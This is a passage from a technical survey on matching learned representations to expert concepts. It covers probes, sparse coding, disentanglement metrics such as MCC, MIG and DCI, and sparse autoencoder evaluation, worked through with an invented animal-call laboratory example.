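The linear probe with the widest margin classifies a recording as an alarm call if the first latent exceeds 0.5. It classifies all the training recordings correctly but misses an alarm call in the rain, where the first latent is 0. A different linear probe would classify all seven cases correctly, but the training data give no reason to prefer it. With more concepts per latent, there may be no linear probe that classifies every case correctly. Someone who knew the three directions could still work out that only an alarm call and rain together give (0, −1).

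Sparse coding does this calculation for each example separately. Given a code y and a "dictionary" W whose columns are the concepts' directions, it looks for the list of concept strengths h that minimises

½ ‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|

Sparse coding balances accurate reconstruction against keeping few concepts active, as SAE training does. But an SAE learns one encoder that estimates h for every example in a single pass, so its estimates can depend on which concepts occurred together in training. Sparse coding also needs far fewer dimensions than a linear readout. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs 20,000.

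A test of the argument used artificial codes made by mixing random concept strengths, labelled by whether concept 1 exceeded 0.5. In training, concept 1 appeared only alongside concepts from the first half of the list, and in testing only alongside concepts from the second half. Sparse coding with the true dictionary was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When sparse coding had to learn the dictionary from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders offered no consistent advantage over a probe on the original codes.

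The SAEs' dictionaries were more at fault than their encoders. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with sparse coding, recovery barely improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Learning the dictionary is therefore the obstacle for both approaches, and nobody can reach the 97% without already knowing the concepts' directions.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the corrected average accuracies are 95.79% for sparse coding, 95.62% for a linear probe on the activations and 94.63% for an SAE. The correction adds missing standard errors for the probe and replaces standard deviations with standard errors elsewhere, without changing the conclusions. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the probe on six, but its average lead over the probe is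 only 0.17 points. On Pythia-70M, sparse coding also led by 0.17 points, with the SAE and the probe both at 92.21%. None of these tasks holds out a combination of concepts from training, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only in artificial codes.

### When two concepts never come apart

Suppose every alarm call came from the ridge and every other call from the valley. The labels "alarm" and "ridge" would then be the same column of ones and zeros, and a probe fitted to either would have the same weights and the same score on every split of the data. Scoring within sites would be impossible because each site would have only one class, and there would be no exceptions to give extra weight. Conditional probing would show no gain, since the site alone would predict every label. More recordings of the same two kinds wouldn't separate the two concepts.

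The laboratory needs recordings that break the usual pairing of call type and site. It could play the sound of a predator in the valley to provoke alarm calls there, and record the animals feeding on the ridge. Even ten recordings of each kind would be informative, because a probe that relies only on the site would get all 20 wrong. If the probe does fail on them, the code may still contain the call type, because the probe was fitted to data in which the wind predicted the label as well as the call did. To find out, the laboratory would have to include some of these exceptions in the training data and fit the probe again.

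Sometimes exceptions don't exist, as when a protein motif occurs in only one family. Artificial examples, such as valley recordings with ridge wind added, can substitute for them if the editing changes nothing else. Otherwise, a high score is evidence only that the code contains the motif or something else that all members of the family share.

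## Testing whether one latent variable matches one concept

A linear probe combines all the latents in a code, so even a perfect score with no confound leaves open whether any single latent follows the concept. Suppose the experts rate the urgency and the pitch of each call, both ratings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two are unrelated. In one version of the invented model, latent 1 equals urgency and latent 2 equals pitch. A second version has the same code rotated by 45 degrees:

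latent 1 = (urgency + pitch)/√2  and  latent 2 = (pitch − urgency)/√2

A probe can still recover urgency exactly, as (latent 1 − latent 2)/√2, so its R² is 1 for both versions. But each rotated latent has an absolute correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with urgency, so it predicts only half of the variance in urgency on its own. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't distinguish the two versions either, because rotating the code doesn't change the sum of the squared weights.

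### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

One might hope that training would find the unrotated version by itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that nothing in the data alone favours it. Start from an ideal code whose latents are independent and each follow one factor, and build a second code from it:

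1. Replace each latent's value by its percentile, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the code so that every new latent is a weighted sum of all the old ones. A cloud of independent standard normal variables looks the same from every angle, so the new latents are independent standard normal variables too.
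4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns each latent to its original distribution.

The second code has exactly the same distribution as the first, but a change in one factor now changes every latent. A decoder that begins by reversing the four steps generates exactly the same data. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, and almost any rotation chosen at random mixes all the factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that collecting more data doesn't help, because no possible data can distinguish the two models.

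A trained model can still separate the factors despite the theorem, because its architecture and training method favour some codes over others, and the favoured code may happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six variants of the VAE designed to promote disentanglement, each with six settings and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

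Good runs were also hard to identify without labels, because reconstruction error and similar measures were not reliable guides. Settings that scored well with one seed did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset and score, but in only 59.3% when the dataset changed. Choosing the best of 50 runs by disentanglement score uses labels, so the final test needs labels not used in that choice.

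Most of the variants made random samples from the latents' Gaussian distributions less correlated, as intended. But the means of those distributions tended to become more correlated as the penalty grew.

### Assumptions that make recovery possible

A model is identifiable if its fit to the data determines the code, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the latents. Much of the theory comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent sources from an unknown mixture.

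One approach uses an extra observed variable, such as the time of a recording or a class label. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) sets out a general form of this approach, and *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) applies it to VAEs. Both assume that the latents are independent for each value of the extra variable. Suppose that on windy days the standard deviation of pitch doubles, while urgency varies as before. Rotating the two latents by 45 degrees would leave them uncorrelated on calm days but give them a correlation of 0.6 on windy ones, which rules out the rotation. If wind changed only the average pitch, the rotated latents would stay uncorrelated on both kinds of day, so the rotation would remain possible.

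This approach needs an extra variable that takes many different values. For n latents, *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024) cites one result that recovers single latents from 2n + 1 values and another that recovers only groups of latents from n + 1. With 64 latents, the first requires 129 values and the second 65, so using the identities of 50 animals as the extra variable would not be enough for either. The extra variable also shouldn't be the concept's own label, for the reason given earlier.

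Another approach relies on how factors change over time. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) assume that at each moment most factors barely change and a few jump. If pitch jumps while urgency stays the same, the code moves parallel to one axis. If the code were rotated by 45 degrees, the same jump would move it diagonally, so a model whose prior favours sparse changes can distinguish the two codes. They found such sparse changes in the positions and sizes of objects in over 300,000 transitions between video frames. Their proof assumes that the factors are independent, but they also found that the factors are related, since an object's motion often changes both its position and its apparent size.

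A third possibility is to assume that the mixing is sparse. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, require each source to be the only one shared by some set of measurements. Suppose three measurements depend on sources 1 and 2, sources 2 and 3, and sources 1 and 3, respectively. Then only source 1 affects both the first and third measurements, and the other two sources can be isolated in the same way. A rotation would make the measurements depend on more sources, so choosing the sparsest model excludes it. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) points out that the condition has to hold for every source, and that the guarantee fails when there are more measurements than sources, as with a spectrogram that has thousands of entries and 64 latents. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) instead assumes sparsity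 in how latents depend on actions and on earlier latents.

| Assumption | What the data still leave open |
|---|---|
| Latents are independent given an extra variable that changes more than their averages | Order of the latents, and a separate transformation of each |
| The same, but only the averages change | A linear mixture of the latents as well |
| Sparse changes over time | Order and signs |
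| Sparse mixing | Order, and an invertible transformation of each latent |

People who build models of sound can use knowledge about frequencies in a similar way, but without such a guarantee. In *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) split speech into frequency components and gave each its own group of latents. The groups became specific to single factors when those factors had distinct frequency signatures. On real speech, the codes scored higher than those of VAEs on one disentanglement measure but lower on another, modularity.

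### Three scores for single latents

Consider a milder rotation, of about 37 degrees, and a third latent that carries no information about either concept. The correlations are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pitch | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each concept with a different latent and averages the absolute correlations, using the pairing that gives the highest result. For d concepts,

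MCC = (1/d) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |corr(cᵢ, z_π(i))|

Pairing urgency with latent 1 and pitch with latent 2 gives (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8, while the reverse pairing gives 0.6, so the MCC is 0.8. Rank correlations work better when a latent may always rise with its concept but not in a straight line.

The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latents that carry the most information about each concept:

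MIG = (1/d) Σᵢ [ I(best latent; cᵢ) − I(second-best latent; cᵢ) ] / H(cᵢ)

H is the concept's entropy, its total uncertainty. If the variables follow bell curves, correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to about 0.74 and 0.32 bits of mutual information. If each concept is divided into 20 equally common bins, H is about 4.3 bits, so the MIG is (0.74 − 0.32) / 4.3, or roughly 0.1.

Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) are three scores based on how important each latent is to a probe for each concept. Let R_ij be the importance of latent i for concept j. For each latent, divide its importances by their sum to get shares p, and for each concept do the same to get shares q. With m latents, the first two scores are

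Dᵢ = 1 − H(p)/log d  and  Cⱼ = 1 − H(q)/log m

and one then averages them, weighting each latent or concept by its total importance. Dᵢ is 1 if latent i matters for only one concept, and Cⱼ is 1 if concept j relies on only one latent. A low Cⱼ can also mean that a concept has split into several latents. Informativeness is the quality of the prediction, such as R².

In the example, the absolute weights of a linear probe can serve as importances. Latent 1 has weights of 0.8 for urgency and 0.6 for pitch, so its shares are 0.57 and 0.43, with an entropy of 0.985 bits. The maximum for two concepts is 1 bit, so its disentanglement is only 0.015. The completeness score uses a maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which gives 0.38.

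| | Aligned | Rotated by 37° | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, R² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 1 | about 0.1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The same code has a high MCC of 0.8 but a DCI disentanglement score of only 0.01. The DCI score also depends on the probe and how its importances are calculated. Using squared weights as importances would raise the score to 0.06, while Locatello and colleagues took their importances from boosted decision trees.

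MIG can also miss when one latent combines two concepts. Suppose one latent has four levels, one for each combination of alarm or other call and adult or juvenile caller, and no other latent carries information about either concept. The MIG is then 1, because each concept has one fully informative latent and the others carry no information about it. The DCI disentanglement of that latent is 0, because it follows both concepts. On the image datasets, MIG and DCI disentanglement still tended to rank models similarly. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and found systematic differences between scores, due both to their definitions and to how they estimate the relation between latents and factors.

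### Testing the scores on codes built by hand

When a trained model gets an unexpected score, the fault could lie in the model or in the metric. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, removed this ambiguity by not training an encoder. They drew random values for a set of known factors, usually 1,000 samples of five factors, and computed the codes from them with fixed formulas, so the correct verdict was known in every case. Some codes rescaled each factor or applied a nonlinear function to it. Others mixed the factors, dropped some, copied them, spread each over several latents or consisted of pure noise.

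In a count of 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering latent factors, 25 relied on the MCC score, nine on R² and two on DCI.

**Correlated factors.** Suppose the two latents are c₁ + ½c₂ and ½c₁ + c₂. If the factors have a correlation of ρ, each latent's correlation with its main factor is

(1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

The MCC of this mixed code is 0.89 for unrelated factors and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, although the mixing is identical. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that the MCC of mixed codes approached that of perfect codes as the correlation grew. For particular mixtures, correlation can instead lower the MCC. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, one latent is the difference between urgency and pitch, and the MCC falls from 0.71 for unrelated factors to 0.60 for ρ = 0.9. DCI disentanglement was near zero for any moderate mixture, so it could not distinguish a mixed code from a useless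 one. R² was unaffected by the correlation, but it is the same for mixed and unmixed codes.

If a code keeps only one of ten factors, the usual calculation gives an MCC of 1 because there is only one pair to match. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement and completeness also approach 1 in large samples, because a factor that no latent predicts has no importance and drops out of the averages. The caption of one of their plots seems to contradict this, as it describes DCI disentanglement declining steadily when factors are dropped. The average R² falls as it should, to about 0.1 when one of ten independent factors remains.

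A code can drop a factor without losing information if that factor can be computed from the ones it keeps. If one factor is the cube of another, a nonlinear probe can recover the cube from the original factor, and R² and DCI stay high. A factor can also depend on two others jointly. Voltage is current times resistance, so a code that keeps current and resistance also retains the voltage, but none of the scores detected this kind of redundancy.

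A code may spread one factor over several latents, as when it represents an angle by its sine and cosine, neither of which is enough to recover the angle alone. For such codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to 0.65 with ten, even though every factor was fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1, because each latent still depended on only one factor. For linear mixtures, however, DCI misleadingly rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to 0.80 with ten. All the scores stayed stable only when the latents were plain copies of the factors.

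**Small samples.** Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise, with half as many latents as samples and as many factors as latents. They don't state the sample size, but the theoretical values they list beside the result fit ten latents, which would mean 20 samples. A rough calculation for that case gives a chance MCC of only about 0.4, so the 0.83 may come from a smaller sample or from an error. R² stayed close to zero for noise because they measured it on held-out samples.

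Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out random encoders and yes-or-no factors. A VAE probed for alarm calls has both, so their exact figures may not apply to it. They recommend R² for correlated factors, but R² cannot show whether each concept has its own latent.

### How good a match chance can produce

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of latents m reaches about a tenth of the number of labelled examples n. Their own derivation suggests a more precise guide. If a latent has nothing to do with a concept, its measured correlation scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The best of m such correlations is roughly

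√(2 ln m / n)

| Latents (m) | Labels (n) | m/n | Best chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 0.19 |

The first two rows have the same ratio but very different chance correlations. Going from 64 latents to 10,000 raises m/n more than 150-fold but raises the chance correlation only from 0.13 to 0.19. The number of labels affects the chance correlation far more than the number of latents does, so the ratio of 0.1 is better treated as a reminder to check the chance correlation than as a safety limit.

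These figures assume independent examples. In the earlier test set, 400 recordings from ten animals carried about as much information as 107 independent ones. If the effective size of a 500-recording set shrank in the same proportion, the chance correlations would nearly double, to 0.25 for 64 latents and 0.37 for 10,000. The noise and shuffled-label controls described earlier measure the chance correlation directly. If the laboratory instead chooses the best latent on one set of animals and tests it on another with 500 independent labels, a latent unrelated to the concept will typically have a correlation within about 0.09 of zero, however many latents were searched.

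Chance matches can also hide a real concept. If urgency depends equally on all 64 latents, its correlation with each is 1/√64, or 0.125, which is about the same as the best chance correlation with 500 labels. Testing the latents one at a time would not distinguish urgency from chance, although a linear probe on all 64 could recover it perfectly.

### Predicting the code from the labels

Probes normally go from the code to one concept at a time, and can therefore miss a code organised around combinations. Suppose the recordings form four tight groups of equal size in a code with two latents:

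| | Adult | Juvenile |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm call | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Other call | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Latent 2 gives the caller's age, but alarm calls occupy two opposite corners of the latent space. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as in the Othello example, so a linear probe for alarm calls does no better than guessing. The age and alarm-call labels together still determine which corner a recording is in.

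Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, turn this observation into a test. They group the codes into K clusters by distance, describe each example by all its labels at once, and fit a linear classifier that predicts the cluster from the labels. On held-out examples they then estimate

I(cluster; labels) = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

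using the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the last term. Since this loss can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, the estimate tends to be too low rather than too high. In the example, H(cluster) is 2 bits and the labels remove all of it, so the score is 2 bits. The reverse predictivity described earlier also predicts the code from the concepts, but it does so by linear regression on the code itself, without clusters.

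Laina and colleagues applied the test to image encoders trained without labels, using 1,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs. The test ranked the encoders similarly to ordinary probes, but not identically. The encoder DINO had a higher ordinary probe accuracy than OBoW (75.3% against 73.8%) but a lower normalised information score (68.7 against 71.5 out of 100). Some clusters divided the photographs more finely than ImageNet's labels do. Two clusters matched "French horn", and only an added label for people explained the difference between them. An ordinary probe for "French horn" would have treated both clusters as the same.

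The added labels came from automatic classifiers, whose mistakes can lower the score. The score also grows with the number of clusters, K, so comparisons need the same K. Because the clusters depend on distances, a concept that causes only small changes in the code may not affect them.

To test whether one latent matches one concept, one can predict that latent from the labels. In the code rotated by 37 degrees, urgency explains 64% of the variance of latent 1 and pitch explains the other 36%, so the latent is a mixture of the two. Reverse probing cannot settle this question, because rotating a code leaves all distances, and hence the clusters, unchanged.

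### Whether each concept needs its own latent

The best reason to want one latent per concept is that people can then find concepts they have no labels for. The laboratory can listen to the recordings with the highest and lowest values of each of its 64 latents and try to name what changes. It cannot do this for every direction, because there are infinitely many. In a rotated code, the 64 axes are no more meaningful than any other directions.

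Researchers have also expected classifiers to need fewer labels when trained on disentangled codes. Locatello and colleagues tested this by dividing the accuracy of classifiers trained with 100 labels by the accuracy of those trained with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is weak evidence against the idea because few of the models were well disentangled.

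For many purposes, it is enough for a concept to match a direction or a small group of latents. A probe can predict urgency equally well from a rotated code, and a researcher can change urgency by moving the code along the probe's direction. Some concepts don't fit on one axis. The direction a caller faces is an angle, so a single latent would have to jump at some point around the circle, but two latents can represent the angle's sine and cosine.

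It may also be impossible to give every expert concept its own latent. Current, resistance and voltage are three sensible labels for only two independent quantities. If urgency and loudness have a correlation of 0.8, two uncorrelated latents can reach an MCC of at most 0.89 with them, so a VAE that follows its training objective closely will score below 1 even if it has learned both concepts perfectly.

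The laboratory therefore needs a matching latent to claim that latent 17 is the urgency latent, but not to claim that the model has learned urgency. To show the difference, it can report the R² of a probe on the whole code next to the R² of the best single latent, chosen on the training animals. Both would be 1 for the aligned code. For the code rotated by 45 degrees, the R² would be 1 for the whole code and 0.5 for the best single latent.

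## Matching sparse autoencoder latents to expert annotations

When no latent in a model's own code matches a concept, researchers often train an SAE and look for the concept among its latents instead. Suppose the invented laboratory picks a layer of its VAE's encoder that has 256 activations. It runs its unlabelled archive through the frozen model, stores the activations for every recording, and trains an SAE with 4,096 latents to minimise

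‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

where x is the vector of activations, x̂ its reconstruction and the fⱼ the SAE's latents. Newer designs limit the number of active latents directly instead of through the penalty λ. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each example, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations from its first few latents alone, then from a larger group, and so on up to the full set. None of this training uses labels.

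Matching tests whether the SAE has gathered the concept into one latent or a handful. The laboratory would learn little from probing all 4,096 latents at once, because they can't contain more information about alarm calls than the 256 activations do. A match requires the model to represent the concept and the SAE to separate it from everything else, so a failed match may be due to either the model or the SAE.

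### Two ways to score a match

In *SAEBench*, a set of eight benchmarks for SAEs on language models, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe k-sparse probing. They compare each latent's average value on examples with and without the concept. They then keep the k latents whose averages differ most, fit a linear probe to those alone and report its accuracy. They use k = 1, 2 and 5, and focus on k = 1.

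The other common method, best-F1 matching, scores each latent by F1 without fitting a probe. InterPLM's matching also uses F1, but best-F1 matching counts a latent as "on" whenever its value is above zero and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

A 1-sparse probe and best-F1 matching can give different results for the same latent. Suppose latent 417 has a value of about 5 on alarm calls and 0.1 on all other calls. A 1-sparse probe can put its cut-off at 2 and classify every recording correctly. Best-F1 matching counts the latent as on for every recording, so its F1 on the balanced test set is 0.67, the same as for an uninformative latent that is always on. InterPLM reduced this problem by trying several cut-offs.

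### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may divide a concept among several latents, which is called feature splitting. If 600 of the 1,000 alarm calls warn of ground predators and 400 warn of eagles, the SAE may learn one latent for each kind. Even if each latent detects its own kind perfectly, their F1 scores for "alarm call" are only 0.75 and 0.57. Splitting tends to increase as the SAE gets more latents.

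Feature absorption is harder to notice. It can occur when one concept includes another, as "mammal" includes "pig", and the penalty on active latents makes it more likely. Suppose every alarm call adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, and an eagle alarm adds a second vector of length 1 at right angles to the first. With one latent for each vector, an eagle alarm activates two latents with a value of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the diagonal can reconstruct the same activations with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours an "eagle alarm" latent that includes the general alarm part, and a general alarm latent that stays off during eagle alarms.

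If only 100 of the 1,000 alarm calls were eagle alarms, the general latent could miss all of them and still have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. The gaps can also be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that is on for 95% of words starting with S and off for an arbitrary 5%.

### Combining several latents

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, allow a concept to match a group of latents. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, selects latents with a version of F1 that can favour precision P over recall R:

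F_β = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. They recommend β = 0.5, because a latent that will be part of a group doesn't need to find every example by itself.

Take 12 invented recordings, of which numbers 1 to 6 are alarm calls, and three SAE latents:

| Latent | On in recordings | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 (ground-predator alarms) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
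| 902 (eagle alarms) | 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 88 (loud calls) | 1 to 9 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Best-F1 matching would choose latent 88 and mistake loudness for alarm. The algorithm does the following:

1. It picks latent 417, which has the highest F0.5, and crosses off recordings 1, 2 and 3. The group's F1 is 0.67.
2. It scores the latents again on the alarm calls that remain, numbers 4, 5 and 6. Latent 902 now has an F0.5 of 0.91 and latent 88 only 0.38, so latent 902 joins the group. The group counts as on if either latent is on, which gives an F1 of 0.91.
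3. Only latent 88 covers recording 6. Adding it would turn the group on for recordings 7, 8 and 9 as well and lower the F1 to 0.80, so the algorithm stops without it.

Crossing off the recordings already covered makes a large difference. On photographs of everyday scenes, one SAE with 256 latents scored 0.34 when the algorithm could use up to ten latents per concept. Taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores gave 0.08.

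Klotz and colleagues calculated those scores by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger SAE offers more chance matches of the kind calculated in the previous section. They tested four SAE designs with 128 to 4,096 latents on two labelled collections, CUB (bird photographs with 312 attributes) and COCO (everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object). Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. But with CLIP, every SAE scored well below a linear probe on the original activations, so small groups of latents did not capture much of the label information in those activations.

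The SAEs used the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, which are image encoders, not generative models. The results therefore concern SAEs and methods for matching their latents to expert annotations. Testing the latent codes of a VAE or a diffusion model would require repeating the experiments on that model.

### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

A latent may match a concept well on ordinary photographs because of a confound. The four images that most strongly activated one latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. The latent apparently responded to the setting as well as the object.

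To separate the two, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs. In the bird pairs, the generator changed one attribute, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept the pose and background. In the scene pairs, it removed one kind of object. After checks by a classifier and people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

They then computed whether the matched group of latents was on (1) or off (0) before and after each edit. Let Δ_add be the average change for the attribute that was added and Δ_rem the average change for the one that was removed. The score is

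TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose an edit changes a plain breast to a spotted one in each of 100 pairs. The "spotted" latents switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.55. The "plain" latents switch off in 45 and on in 5, so Δ_rem is −0.40. The score is 0.95 out of a possible 2. For scenes, where the edits only remove objects, the maximum is 1.

This score separated trained SAEs from the controls better than any other that Klotz and colleagues tried. It fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. The matching score also fell clearly, but not as far, presumably because some latents match annotations by chance. There is no reason to expect those latents to change in the right direction when someone edits the picture. Some established measures were much worse at separating trained SAEs from the controls. On one, which compares the neighbours of each image before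 and after the SAE, the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of the edited bird pairs that the classifier had passed. Latents matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also switched in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes, rates that Klotz and colleagues consider low. Random switching in both directions cancels out in the average, so it shouldn't inflate the score much, but it would cause problems for anyone reading attributes from a single image.

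More latents did not always help. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird codes, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For scenes, the match improved with size in all four designs, but the response to edits eventually declined in three of them. This may be partly because a larger SAE has more latents that could fit the setting where an object usually appears. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2's bird codes responded best to edits at the largest sizes.

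Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. But their largest had 4,096 latents, so the advice doesn't apply directly to language models, where SAEs often have tens of thousands. Karvonen and colleagues found a related problem in language models, where absorption became worse in every design when they increased the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

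### How well random SAEs do

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what happens when part of an SAE cannot learn freely. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one control, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained only the cut-offs and the decoder. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points.

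With a single latent per concept, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE had a probing accuracy of 0.72, and the best control, which had a frozen decoder, had 0.69. Guessing would score 0.50, so the control achieved 87% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. The gap was not statistically significant with three training runs of each. At a later layer, the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best control scored 0.76. Across all layers, models and controls, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons.

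The result looks less damaging given that sparse probing tests the encoder, which produces the latents' values, and ignores the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions and found that its probing accuracy with five latents hardly changed (0.857 against 0.858). An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore still train the encoder that the benchmark tests.

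The frozen encoder is the more informative control. With one latent it scored 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing the same layer's raw activations without an SAE. With five latents it scored 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Chanin made both the encoder and the decoder random, tuning only the cut-off, and got 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE. So a trained encoder helps isolate concepts, by about 12 points in both studies.

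Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead and trained the SAE normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in others they replaced all the weights except the word embeddings. They also used the models before any training. A further control gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

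They scored the latents by automatic explanation. As in InterPLM, a language model described each latent, but here it then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated the latent. In many settings, SAEs on random models scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones. Only the control with changing word vectors scored about at chance.

| Study | Random part | Trained part | Score of the control against the normal SAE |
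|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | SAE decoder | Language model, SAE encoder | 0.69 against 0.72 (one latent) |
| Korznikov and colleagues | SAE encoder | Language model, SAE cut-offs and decoder | 0.64 against 0.72 (one latent) |
| Chanin | Whole SAE, apart from a tuned cut-off | Language model | 0.74 against 0.86 (five latents) |
| Heap and colleagues | Language model | SAE | Often similar (automatic explanations) |

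These results are compatible because one control removes the SAE's training and the other removes the model's. A random SAE on a trained model shows what almost any set of directions can recover from the model's activations, whereas a trained SAE on a random model shows what an SAE can find in the input when the model has learned nothing. A random transformer's activations still encode the current word, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

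Heap and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the entropy of each latent's activity over different words, which is 0 if the latent responds to only one word. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. Aggregate explanation scores did not show this difference.

Some earlier studies found a clear advantage for trained models. Heap and colleagues cite one on single-layer transformers, and their own smallest models also showed a larger gap. They cite another on models trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. How well a random model does depends on how much of the concept is visible in a single word or amino acid. InterPLM's scrambled protein model fits this explanation, since its SAE latents matched single amino acids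 but no complex biological concepts.

### Known features that SAEs miss

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real model represents, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active in each example. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only three directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although its reconstructions explained about two thirds of the variance.

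They then made some features far more common than others, as in real data. The most common were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which contribute little to the reconstruction error.

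This failure matters for matching because expert concepts are often rare. Klotz and colleagues saw a likely case with purple underparts, which few of the birds have. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed purple underparts.

The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike those in real data. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with related features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. But this advantage may not carry over to real models. On Gemma-2-2B, partly frozen TopK SAEs were about as competitive with their trained version as partly frozen SAEs of other designs were with theirs.

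### Which benchmark scores are reliable

Chanin tested whether the benchmarks' scores were repeatable by running each benchmark five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation s, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

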